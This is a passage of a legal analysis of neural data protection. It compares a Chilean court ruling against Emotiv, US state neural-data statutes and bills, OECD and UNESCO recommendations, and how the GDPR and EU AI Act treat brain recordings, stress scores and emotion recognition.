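On balance, the case was an ordinary data dispute with one important holding, that anonymising brain recordings does not remove the need for consent to use them in research. If other Chilean courts follow it, the holding would matter to AI developers, who often obtain recordings already anonymised. A company might argue that training a commercial model is not scientific research. Only the court's broader remark about new uses clearly covers that case.

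Stanford Law School is more concerned about what happens after the recording. Insight also produces performance metrics, detects facial expressions and recognizes "mental commands". The court did not explain how the law should classify these outputs, and after the health institute's decision it was unclear who would supervise them. The deletion order is less of a problem, because "all the information" relating to Girardi's use of the device includes any scores stored in his account. The uncertainty is about how to prevent misuse, since a user can sue after a company misuses a stress score, but nobody has told companies what they may do with one.

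A general data protection law may settle more of this than the neuroprotection bill. Law 21.719, published in December 2024 with a start date of 1 December 2026, overhauls the 1999 statute and creates a data protection agency. Belisario and colleagues, who discuss the reform as a bill, describe it as an attempt to match European standards. They would rather regulate brain recordings through data protection law than through a special law on neurorights. The new law's definition of sensitive data includes health data, biometric data and a person's biological profile, but does not name neural data. A hospital EEG should qualify as health data, but a concentration score from a headband is harder to classify because it may not concern an illness or identify anyone. The new agency could decide such cases.

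### How far "information coming from" brain activity could reach

The amendment's wording is broader than the court needed for Girardi's case. A score that software calculates from an EEG recording comes from brain activity, and the amendment does not exclude calculated information. Such derived data therefore have a good claim to constitutional protection, though no statute specifies what that protection involves.

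Read literally, though, the phrase covers far too much, including speech, typing and diaries, which also come from brain activity. A court would have to limit it, most naturally to information obtained by measuring the nervous system. Some legislators are stretching the amendment in other ways. In July 2026, CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026) reported that the Chamber's science committee had approved in general three bills on children's use of online platforms. One invokes the constitutional protection of brain activity to regulate algorithms, although a social media feed records no brain signals.

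The weights of a trained model, the numbers it learns from its data, are a harder case. If a developer trains a model on EEG recordings from ten thousand people, the weights contain information that came from their brains. Unlike data protection law, the constitutional phrase does not require that information to be about an identifiable person. But a *recurso de protección* requires an identifiable victim. The Court of Appeals stressed that nobody can bring one on behalf of the public, and a participant who shaped each weight very slightly would struggle to show a personal injury. The order against Emotiv would not help much either, since it covered information stored in relation to one man's use of one device. A brain digital twin would be an easier case because a single person could complain. Even then, a judge would have to decide whether deletion means erasing the recordings, the model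 or both.

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues write that neural data "represent a model of the mind of a person". This exaggerates what a consumer headband records, but it would be literally true of a whole brain emulation. The amendment names only brain activity, so it covers the activity recordings that would go into an emulation but does not obviously protect the wiring map, which shows structure. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues argue that structural neural data should get more protection than functional data, because structural data reveal lasting characteristics of a person.

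Congress could close this gap in the implementing law. In an editorial on the amendment, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák quote a definition of neurotechnology that includes devices used to "emulate" the structure and function of a person's neural systems. A statute with that definition could regulate an emulation directly, and nobody would have to argue that a program is information. Chilean law already bans cloning by name, as the EU Charter does. The ban is in Law 20.120, the research statute that the court relied on to decide Girardi's case.

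## Neural data statutes in the United States, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, eight months after Chile's Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, the Neurorights Foundation published *Safeguarding Brain Data*, an audit of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. Jared Genser, Stephen Damianos and Rafael Yuste compared the companies' privacy policies and user agreements with international privacy standards. They reviewed what the companies told users, what data the companies collected and stored, whom they shared it with, what rights users had and how the data was secured. By their count, 29 of the 30 appeared to have access to customers' neural data and put no meaningful limits on that access.

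The audit covered only documents, so it shows what companies allowed themselves to do but not what they did. A vague policy may only mean that a start-up copied one from an ordinary app. The Foundation was also campaigning for laws that such a finding would support. The finding still matters because an American who buys a headband online has often had little protection beyond the seller's promises. The main federal medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not to a company that sells wellness gadgets directly to the public.

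State legislatures began to fill this gap the same month. By December 2026 six states had passed laws that name neural data, often with little opposition. California's bill passed 38 to 0 and 76 to 0, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*. None of the six states amended its constitution as Chile had. Most added a few words to an existing privacy statute, which determines who must comply and what they must do.

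In the table, "opt in" means a company needs consent before it processes neural data that the law treats as sensitive. "Opt out" means it can process such data until the user objects.

| Law | In force from | Who must comply | User's choice | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | 7 August 2024 | Organisations with data on 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling data | Opt in | Attorney general and district attorneys |
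| California SB 1223 | 1 January 2025 | Businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million, or that trade in data on 100,000 residents or households, or that earn half their revenue from such trade | Opt out | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |
| Montana SB 163 | 1 October 2025 | Companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data | Opt in | Attorney general |
| Vermont Act 101 (H.814) | 18 May 2026 | Nobody | None | Nobody |
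| Connecticut SB 1295 | 1 July 2026 | Any business that processes sensitive data | Opt in | Attorney general |
| Delaware HB 380 | 1 January 2027 | Businesses with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if selling data brings in over 20% of revenue, and third parties that acquire the data | Opt in | Attorney general |
| Vermont Act 145 (S.71) | 1 January 2028 | Businesses with sensitive data on 3,000 residents or any personal data on 35,000, or that offer data on 3,000 for sale | Opt in | Attorney general |

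Suppose a woman wears an EEG headband to bed and a wristband during the day. The headband's app calculates a nightly stress score from her brainwaves. The wristband picks up electrical signals at her wrist, and its app calculates a similar score from the tension in her forearm. Whether the law treats any of this as neural data depends on where she lives.

### Colorado's identification condition

Colorado's governor signed HB 24-1058 on 17 April 2024. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024), defines neural data as information that is obtained by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous systems and that a device can process. The EEG recording clearly fits this definition, and the wristband signals probably do too.

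But the legislature added neural data to the list of sensitive data only as part of a wider category, "biological data", which covers only data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes", alone or with other personal data. The headband company identifies its customer by her email address and uses her brainwaves only to score her sleep and stress. On this reading, her brainwaves are not sensitive data, and the amendment does not require her consent. The same is true of the wristband's data and both scores. If the company used her brainwaves to recognize her and unlock her account, the recordings would become sensitive data.

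Victory doubts that the definition covers many consumer products, if any, because companies do not normally use neural data for identification. Because the condition depends on how a company uses a recording, even brainwaves distinctive enough to identify a person are not covered until someone intends to use them for that purpose.

She could argue instead that the act covers all neural data, whatever the use, because it states that biological data "includes" neural data. The legislature's findings help her a little, since the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) refers to the state's existing protections for data about "bodily or mental functions" and says it is expanding them. But the same passage repeats the identification condition in describing what the expansion adds, so the narrow reading is probably right.

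Her recordings are still ordinary personal data in Colorado. She can ask for a copy, have them deleted and opt out of their sale, and if they reveal a health condition, an older part of the statute makes them sensitive data. But the statute applies only to companies above a certain size. A company that doesn't sell data must hold information on about 100,000 of Colorado's roughly six million residents, and few headband makers are likely to.

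### California's right to limit

California's SB 1223, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, has no identification condition. It covers information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", but not information inferred from "nonneural information". The EEG recording qualifies, and the stress score computed from it most likely does too, because the exception applies only to inferences from other kinds of data.

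The wristband is a harder case. The manufacturer could argue that the band measures muscle activity and that nerve activity is only inferred from it, which would bring the signals within the exception. Meta's description of the band would support this argument, while Kaifosh and Reardon's would support the opposite one. The customer could reasonably reply that a muscle fibre normally fires only when its motor neuron does, so the signal tracks the nerve quite closely. Whichever side wins, the wristband's stress score should get the same legal treatment as the signals it came from.

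The California Consumer Privacy Act, as amended by SB 1223, gives brainwave data extra protection only when a company uses it to infer something about a person. Brainwaves used only to steer a video game get ordinary protection, but the extra protection applies once the company turns them into a stress score. This condition is better for headband users than Colorado's because headband apps typically make such inferences.

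The protection itself is weaker, because the company does not have to ask for her consent first. She has a right to limit its use of her sensitive information, roughly to what an average customer would expect from the product, but she has to know that the right exists. An app sold as a stress tracker can go on tracking her stress, but she could stop the company from using the score to choose her advertisements. A companion act from the same year, AB 1008, concerns personal information inside AI systems.

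### Montana and Connecticut

Montana has the most elaborate definition, though it may apply to the fewest companies. SB 163 amended the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act to cover "neurotechnology data". According to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025), the term includes information that neurotechnologies capture, information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, and data associated with the activity of neurons or glial cells, which support the neurons. It excludes the "downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as pupil dilation, breathing rate and motor activity.

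The EEG recording and its stress score both fit this definition. The wristband signals probably don't, because muscle contraction is a physical effect of neural activity, and Montana's law expressly lists motor activity as one such effect. Data recorded directly from a nerve in the same arm would be covered.

Montana's duties may have little practical effect because they fall only on an "entity". The legislature kept the old definition of that word, an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or "collects, uses, or analyzes genetic data". A headband company normally does neither. Victory suggests that the drafters may have kept the old wording by accident. A sympathetic judge might interpret the term more broadly because the amendment otherwise achieves very little, but would have to read neurotechnology into a clause about genes. SB 2994, a 2026 bill in Illinois, uses nearly the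 same definition of neurotechnology data but also rewrites "entity" to include companies that sell neurotechnology, a change that Montana's law needs too.

Connecticut took the opposite approach, using a short but broad definition. SB 1295, in force since July 2026, covers "any information" from measuring the activity of the central nervous system. The EEG recording is neural data, and the stress score from it very likely is too, since Connecticut has no exception for inferences. The wristband's muscle signals and the score from them are not neural data. Under the neural data rules, a company that sold both products would need opt-in consent to process her brainwaves but not her muscle signals, even if it learned exactly the same thing about her from both scores.

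The motor neurons that drive the forearm cross the boundary between the central and peripheral nervous systems. They begin in the spinal cord, which is central, and leave it as peripheral nerves. Victory doubts that anyone can separate data from the two systems. A customer might therefore claim that the wristband indirectly measures her spinal cord. A court would probably reject this, because by the same logic any record of her typing would measure her brain, and the limit to central nervous system data would exclude nothing.

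Even so, Connecticut protects the headband user better than Colorado or Montana does. Its definition is narrower than theirs, but it does not depend on identification, and the law applies to two-person start-ups as well as large companies.

California and Montana both exclude information inferred from nonneural data. The Neurorights Foundation, which worked on the laws in California, Montana and Colorado, openly advises legislators to leave out data from other body sensors, partly because it considers such data much less sensitive and partly because each type has companies that would fight the bill. It recommends the definition that the American Medical Association adopted in June 2025, which covers the central and peripheral nervous systems and has the same exclusion. This strategy has helped bills pass, but it also means that a stress score's legal status can depend on which part of the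 body the sensor touched. Critics of neural data as a legal category have focused on this weakness.

### Vermont's two laws

Vermont passed two laws in 2026, and the one about neurological rights does almost nothing. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), known as H.814 or Act 101, became law on 18 May. It recognizes that each individual has six rights:

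- mental and neural data privacy
- freedom of thought
- nondiscrimination in the development and use of neurotechnologies
- the right to change a decision about neurotechnology, and to choose how to change it
- protection from interventions in the mind and from unauthorized access to brain activity
- protection from unauthorized changes to "mental functions critical to personality"

The last two are close to Ienca and Andorno's rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity. But the act defines none of its terms, imposes no duties and provides no remedy. It is also loosely worded. Read literally, the fourth right lets each person change "an individual's decision", which could be anyone's. The act does require the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend protections and propose definitions by 15 January 2027.

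The bill that 14 representatives originally introduced in the Vermont General Assembly was much stronger. It would have banned anyone from recording neural data through a brain-computer interface without first giving the person written notice and getting written consent. Sharing the data would have required another written consent with the recipient's name and address. If the person withdrew consent, the company would have had to destroy its records within ten days and tell every recipient. A manufacturer would also have needed consent for "each and every category of action" in which its interface bypassed the user's conscious decisions. The attorney general could have sought up to $10,000 for each violation, and consumers could have sued.

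The House removed all of this before passing the bill. It also replaced "cognitive liberty", the oldest idea in the neurorights debate, with the right to nondiscrimination.

The original bill would have protected fewer people than its penalties suggest, because it defined a brain-computer interface as a device that lets someone interact with a computer "by means of brain activity only". That definition clearly excludes a wristband that reads muscle activity, and may also exclude a headband that only records sleep. However, the bill had no exemption for hospitals or researchers. It did let a guardian consent for a patient who could not, which avoids the worst problem with Chile's neuroprotection bill.

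S.71, or Act 145, does bind companies and is the state's first comprehensive consumer privacy statute. The governor signed it on 16 June. The Vermont General Assembly's *S.71* (2025) uses Connecticut's definition of neural data, so it covers the EEG recording but not the wristband. That definition concerns activity, so it is unclear whether it covers a purely structural scan.

The EEG stress score is less clearly protected in Vermont. The phrase "any information" seems broad enough to include it, but the statute's list of sensitive data adds "or information derived therefrom" to genetic or biometric data and not to neural data. A company could argue that legislators would have repeated those words for neural data if they had wanted to include derived scores. The score would still be personal data, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026)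 notes that the right of access extends to inferences. So she could see her score, but the company might not need her permission to compute it from recordings that it already had permission to make.

Vermont lets a company process the recordings themselves only if it has the person's consent and the processing is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which it collected the data. Accepting broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters does not count as consent, so Emotiv's argument that Girardi had accepted its terms would probably fail there.

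The second condition has a gap, because the company writes the list of purposes. In *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), the law firm Cooley asks whether a company could announce at the outset that it collects neural data for licensing or for training other firms' AI models, and then call those uses necessary. Nothing in the definition of consent clearly rules this out, provided the request is specific. A sale needs separate consent, but a customer keen to try the headband may well agree to both. Cooley also considers it unsettled whether a company may train its own AI on users' recordings to improve the product they bought. The company has a good case here, because the Future of Privacy Forum lists the internal use of data for product improvement among the statute's exceptions.

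Vermont's law will reach fewer early-stage companies than Cooley suggests. Cooley warns that even these companies will have to comply because the threshold is only 3,000 people, but the statute defines a consumer as a Vermont resident, and the state has about 650,000 of them. A company with customers spread evenly across the country would need roughly 1.6 million before 3,000 of them lived in Vermont. Some firms will reach the threshold sooner because they also collect other sensitive data, such as precise location, but a small headband company could operate for years without reaching it.

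The next table shows how the four items in the example fare. Act 101 is missing because it has no definition to apply.

| State | EEG recording | Wristband signals | Stress score from EEG | Stress score from wristband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Sensitive only if used to identify her | Sensitive only if used to identify her | Sensitive only if used to identify her | Sensitive only if used to identify her |
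| California | Covered, with extra protection once used to infer something about her | Disputed | Probably covered | Depends on the status of the signals |
| Montana | Covered, but the seller probably has no duties | Probably excluded as motor activity | Covered, but the seller probably has no duties | Probably excluded |
| Connecticut | Covered | Not covered | Very likely covered | Not covered |
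| Vermont (S.71) | Covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |

### Delaware's rules on sales and inferences

Delaware has the newest of these laws and in several respects the strictest. Governor Matt Meyer signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect a year before Vermont's S.71. It adds neural data to the types of sensitive data covered by the state's privacy act. The EEG recording would count as neural data under any definition another state has used. As in Vermont, a company needs consent to process the data, and the processing must be reasonably necessary for a purpose the company has disclosed.

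The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company may sell a consumer's sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary to provide something she has asked for. Even then, it must give clear notice, obtain her consent and keep a record of the consent for five years. Requiring necessity as well as consent makes Delaware's rule much harder to get around with a long consent form. The headband company could not sell her data to AI developers just by listing such sales among its purposes, because tracking her sleep does not require them.

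McDermott's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026) says that a third party that acquires personal data from a covered company also comes under the law, whatever its size, and that this rule is unique to Delaware. The third party may not process the data without a contract that meets the law's requirements. A small laboratory that bought headband recordings from a covered company to train a model would therefore be bound by the law, however few customers it had.

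Delaware also classifies inferences by what they reveal. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), an inference from other data is sensitive when a company uses it to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category, such as a person's mental health. If the wristband company used its stress score to flag customers with an anxiety disorder, the score would be sensitive whether or not muscle signals count as neural. A score that only recorded a tense afternoon might not qualify, since ordinary stress is not obviously a health condition. That uncertainty seems preferable to Connecticut's rule, under which the anxiety flag would not be neural data, although it could qualify as health data.

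### Exemptions and enforcement

Legal protection for the same brainwaves can depend on who recorded them. Vermont's S.71 exempts health care organisations covered by HIPAA, research covered by the federal rules on human subjects, and de-identified data. Other states' privacy laws have broadly similar exemptions. The new laws therefore mostly don't cover epilepsy recordings made by hospitals or recordings from university experiments. Other rules protect the patients and research participants while the records carry their names, but the hospital or university can usually remove the names and share the files.

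As written, Vermont's test for de-identified data is fairly demanding. The data must not identify anyone, and nobody should reasonably be able to use them to infer information about an identifiable person. The company must also promise publicly not to re-identify the data and bind every recipient by contract. Since brain recordings can be as distinctive as a fingerprint, raw EEG might fail this test even without a name attached. It would pass more easily if a regulator checked only for names and account numbers.

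Vermont's S.71 also does not protect people as consumers when they deal with a company solely as its employees. If a haulage firm made its drivers wear headbands that detect fatigue, the drivers would have no rights against the firm under S.71.

Public officials enforce every binding statute. Californians can sue over some data breaches, but otherwise a user who thinks a company has misused her brainwaves has to persuade an attorney general or a regulator to act. Girardi could not have brought his case against Emotiv under any of these laws. Vermont's legislators evidently had doubts about this arrangement, because they declared that they would consider letting consumers sue if the attorney general did not receive enough money to enforce the law. Until the end of June 2029, Vermont's attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

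There is little sign so far that anyone has used these powers over neural data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) tells companies to expect active enforcement but cites no case. The laws are new, and little enforcement in the first two years would not be surprising even if regulators were keen to act. In Colorado and Montana, there may be very few companies to pursue.

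### Other bills, in the states and in Congress

Legislators in six states introduced nine neural data bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to a survey by Cooley (2026). Several contain provisions that the enacted laws lack.

California's AB 1883 would forbid employers to use surveillance tools that collect neural data. Employers would face penalties of up to $500 per employee for each violation, and workers could sue. A ban is more suitable than a consent rule here because an employee who refuses to wear a headband may lose the job, while a customer who dislikes its terms can buy another one. An employee's signature on a consent form is therefore weak evidence of free agreement. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported on 10 August that the bill had passed the Assembly.

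Illinois legislators have introduced two bills. SB 2994, the bill that repairs Montana's definition of "entity", would also stop health insurers from using neurotechnology data to set terms and employers from using it in hiring. People could sue for at least $2,500 over a negligent violation and at least $15,000 over a reckless or intentional one. HB 5179 would create a separate Protection of Neural Data Act. When a user withdrew consent, a company would have 30 days to delete the data and tell every recipient to do the same. An unlawful transfer would carry presumed damages of $10,000, which matters because the harm from a leaked brain recording is very hard to price. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5179* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Rules Committee on 10 February as the last action.

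A Virginia House subcommittee shelved HB 654 on 4 February. The bill would have made neural data a type of biometric data, which the state defines as data "used to identify a specific individual", so it would have repeated Colorado's mistake of tying protection to identification. Alabama's HB 263 avoids this mistake with a small change. It borrows Colorado's definitions almost unchanged, including the identification condition for biological data, but lists neural data separately, so the condition does not apply to them. It would also bar companies from using people's neural data to market to them without consent.

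The law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, from November 2026, reports that new general privacy statutes take effect in Louisiana and Oklahoma on 1 January 2027 and in Alabama on 1 May. Even if such laws never mention the brain, they can matter to someone who uses an EEG headband, because a recording linked to her account is personal data.

The main proposal in Congress is the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies collect and use neural data and to recommend a federal framework. As introduced, it would not create any new rights over neural data. The study would also cover related data, such as heart rate and eye movements, which can also reveal a person's mental state but which states have mostly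 left out of their definitions.

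## International standards and European law

In Girardi's case, Chilean judges had to rule on an American company's terms. Since 2019, two international organisations have offered governments common standards for neurotechnology. Both standards include the structure of the brain in their definitions, which most US statutes leave out, but nobody can enforce either one in court. The European Union has binding law with heavy fines, which covers many brain recordings without naming them.

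### The OECD's Recommendation of 2019

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology in December 2019, ten months before Chile's senators filed their motion. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) defines "personal brain data" as data "relating to the functioning or structure of the human brain". The data must concern an identified or identifiable individual and include unique information about that person's physiology, health or mental states.

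A wiring map of someone's brain would meet the "structure" part of this definition. The definition is narrower than California's in another way, because it covers only data about the brain. Signals from a wristband would qualify only if a command that has reached the forearm still counts as data about how the brain functions. This limit matters less because the OECD's principle on safeguards also applies to "other information gained through neurotechnology".

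The OECD's definition of neurotechnology, much like the one that Zaror Miralles and colleagues quoted for Chile, includes devices and procedures that "emulate" the structure and function of a person's neural systems. Read literally, the definition covers whole brain emulation. But the drafters did not explain the word "emulate", and they limited the Recommendation to "responsible innovation in neurotechnology for health". They more likely had in mind implants that do the work of damaged nerves.

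The Recommendation contains nine principles for governments, companies and researchers. Most concern how people develop the technology, including safety testing, fair access, public debate and competent oversight bodies. The seventh, on data, calls for clear information about how organisations will use brain data, adequate consent (with special care for people who have difficulty deciding for themselves), and policies against discrimination in employment, insurance and legal proceedings. The ninth calls on governments and companies to prevent "unconsented assessment" and the manipulation of brain states.

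The wording of the OECD recommendation is weak even where its subject is specific. Companies should "promote opportunities" for people to choose how others use their data, including options to delete them, which falls short of a right to deletion. The recommendation is also not binding. The OECD's founding convention lets its governing Council make either decisions that bind members or non-binding recommendations, and the Council chose a recommendation. It asked a committee to report on progress within five years.

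### UNESCO's broader definition

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025 at a conference in Samarkand, after two years of drafting. Its 194 member states negotiated the text word by word, according to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom.

UNESCO's Recommendation defines neural data as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system, including both the brain and the peripheral nerves. It also covers a second class of data, which reflect the nervous system only indirectly or come from other sources, but from which someone could still work out a person's mental state. The guide's examples are eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. No US state has an equivalent to this second class. For the woman with the headband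 and the wristband, the Recommendation covers both recordings and both stress scores.

The definition is so broad that it may also cover an ordinary fitness watch. UNESCO wants states to require an explicit opt-in, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects, processes or shares either class of data, except in life-threatening emergencies. A watch that estimates stress from the pulse would have to meet the same requirement as an EEG headband.

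UNESCO's more specific requests concern settings where consent is weak. It asks states to make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, give workers a joint say in its deployment, and stop employers from collecting such data outside working hours. It also asks states to keep performance-enhancing devices away from healthy children. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* highlights the commercial rules. States should ban marketing to people while they sleep, ban the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, and restrict its use for "nudging", meaning subtle pressure on people's choices. They should also forbid anyone to pressure people into enhancing themselves. Because these rules apply to particular uses, a company could not avoid them by having people sign a long consent form.

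Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) correctly describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance on which states can base national policies. The national commissions' guide says it "prohibits" coercion, which is too strong. UNESCO's constitution requires each member to submit a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year, but those authorities need not act on it. The United States, where Emotiv and Neuralink have their headquarters, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

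Such texts can still influence law. Inside Privacy suggests that legislators could use this one as a starting point, and that regulators could cite it when they enforce existing privacy laws. The EU's AI Act is an example of such influence, since its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Inside Privacy also considers the act partly inspired by UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI, but this is a weaker example because the European Commission had proposed the act seven months before UNESCO adopted its text.

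In an August 2026 report to the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit the coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems, including brain-based lie detection and any decoding that supposedly reads memories or intentions. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) adds that he wants the highest level of legal protection for neural data, with clear limits on their sale, retention and reuse. Guterres would rule out court-ordered scans of suspects, a possibility Ienca and Andorno had left open. He also worries that police could seek existing recordings from a company without touching the suspect. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) gives the example of signals from a gaming headset being used as evidence in court. These recommendations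 do not bind governments either.

### What companies told the OECD

In October 2026 the OECD published a paper on neurodata governance that drew on a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six member countries. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* (2026) reports the main findings.

The firms generally sort their data into four groups: physiological data, non-physiological data, inferred data (such as an AI model's estimate of someone's emotions) and ancillary data (such as a device's own records). They collect, use and make money from these groups so differently that the OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki doubts a single rule would work for all of them. She favours rules that depend on context, purpose and risk. Most of the firms told the OECD they were unsure how the law classifies neurodata and how the rules on medical devices, AI and privacy interact.

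Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation also noticed that the companies in the paper reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported dealing with a data protection authority. Sixteen firms are too few to represent an industry, and the finding may partly reflect how many of them make medical products. Even so, it fits Girardi's case, where a dispute about stored data ended up with a health institute.

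The OECD paper makes five policy recommendations. Governments should clarify how the law classifies neurodata and which companies are "controllers", which decide why and how to use the data, and which are "processors", which act on a controller's instructions. Assigning these roles is a practical problem when a headset maker, a cloud host and an AI developer all handle one recording. The paper also recommends common technical standards, secure ways of sharing data and closer international cooperation. Genser wants a simpler approach that treats neural data and the inferences from them as sensitive from the outset. The UK's Information Commission is already working on guidance about neurodata privacy and hopes to put a draft out for public consultation in early 2027.

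### How the GDPR classifies a brain recording

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers companies of any size, including those outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there. It therefore protects someone in the EU who buys a headband from a two-person start-up in California, while most Americans can't count on similar protection.

The regulation covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A recording linked to a customer's account qualifies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued a joint report on neurodata in 2024. Morrison Foerster's *It's All in Your Head* (2024) explains that the two regulators assumed for their analysis that neural data are personal data, and cited evidence that the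 signals alone may identify someone. The regulation doesn't cover data about the dead or truly anonymous information, and lawyers disagree about whether a trained model's weights can be personal data.

Stricter rules apply to the "special categories" of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include genetic, biometric and health data. Neural data are not listed, so these rules cover a neural recording only if it falls into one of the listed categories.

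Article 9 of the GDPR protects biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Like Colorado's identification condition, this excludes data from a headband that only scores its owner's sleep. The AEPD's *Neurodata* compares brain data with genetic data, since both can identify people, reveal things they do not know about themselves and predict disease. The comparison is reasonable, but Article 9 lists genetic data without any condition about purpose. The comparison is therefore a better argument for amending the GDPR than for interpreting it to cover brain data already.

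More neural data can qualify as health data. The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Its preamble, which guides judges without binding them, extends this to a person's "physiological or biomedical state" regardless of the source. A hospital EEG clearly qualifies, and a consumer sleep recording very probably does.

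It is hard to say whether recordings from a headband that only steers a video game are health data. The company will say that it draws no conclusions about anyone's health, but the player can answer that the same recording might show signs of epilepsy. The EU's Court of Justice gave her argument some support in 2022, when it held that information can be in a special category even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. That case concerned a published declaration naming an official's spouse, from which readers could deduce his sexual orientation. Finding epilepsy in raw EEG takes far more skill. If the mere possibility of inferring a health condition were enough, a great deal of video footage would be health data too. The joint report's view that neural data are "often" biometric or health data is about the strongest claim one can safely make.

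The same test applies to the wristband's muscle signals and the brainwaves. If the two stress scores reveal the same thing about the woman's health, they have the same legal status. On this point, a general definition works better than a special one because it avoids the odd results in Connecticut.

The legal grounds for processing data depend on this classification. For ordinary personal data, a company can choose among six grounds, including the need to perform a contract and its own "legitimate interests", if the customer's interests do not outweigh them. For special category data, JD Supra notes, processing is generally forbidden unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care and scientific research that has a basis in law and proper safeguards. The game company could therefore record ordinary data because the game needs them to work, but would normally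 need the player's explicit consent if her recordings were health data.

Under either classification she can demand a copy of her data, ask for its erasure in many circumstances, complain to a regulator and sue. The right to sue sets the GDPR apart from the American statutes. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Council of Europe, a separate body with 46 member states, is drafting guidelines on how its binding data protection treaty, Convention 108, applies to neural data. The treaty dates from 1981 and does not mention neural data. A June 2025 draft of the guidelines describes neural data as overlapping with biometric and health data. It also distinguishes a patient's consent to a medical procedure from consent to the use of the resulting data, since the two are often confused. A later draft sets aside a chapter for prohibiting or limiting certain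 uses, including marketing, law enforcement and predictive profiling. The guidelines would not create new obligations, but a government that has ratified the treaty would find them harder to ignore than UNESCO's advice.

### Emotion recognition and manipulation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates what a system does with a recording as well as who holds it. Two of its bans, which have applied since February 2025, matter for neurotechnology.

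Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The act treats emotion recognition as drawing on biometric data. Its definition of biometric data covers physiological measurements even if they don't identify anyone, whereas the GDPR's requires identification. An employer that used headbands to infer whether staff were angry or bored would very likely break the law, even if every employee had consented in writing.

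The ban does not cover fatigue detection, which would matter to the lorry drivers in Vermont. The act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion, and gives detecting tiredness in drivers as an example. A European haulage firm could therefore use fatigue headbands without breaching this article, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR, under which regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as free. The position on stress is less certain. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the safety exception narrowly and do not let employers use it for general monitoring of stress levels. Outside work and education, the act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it. A shop, for example, could monitor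 its customers' moods, subject to those duties and to privacy law.

The second ban, as Wiggin summarises it, covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The preamble names "machine-brain interfaces" as a technology that could make this easier. The Commission's guidelines include a hypothetical game, played through a headset, in which AI secretly trains the player's brain so that the AI can extract private information such as bank details. Under the same guidelines, the ban does not affect brain interfaces in general.

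The harm requirement makes this ban much narrower than what UNESCO proposes. Suppose the headband company learned from the woman's brainwaves when she was most suggestible in the evening, and showed her mattress advertisements then. UNESCO would want rules against this even if the mattress was good. Ienca and Andorno's right to psychological continuity, which does not depend on harm, would also cover it. Under the AI Act, she would have to point to significant harm, and buying a mattress she didn't need probably wouldn't be enough. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that a system that escapes the bans may still be unlawful under other laws such as the GDPR, under which the company would have to explain its legal ground for using her sleep recordings to time advertisements.

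### The European Group on Ethics and "neuro-AI"

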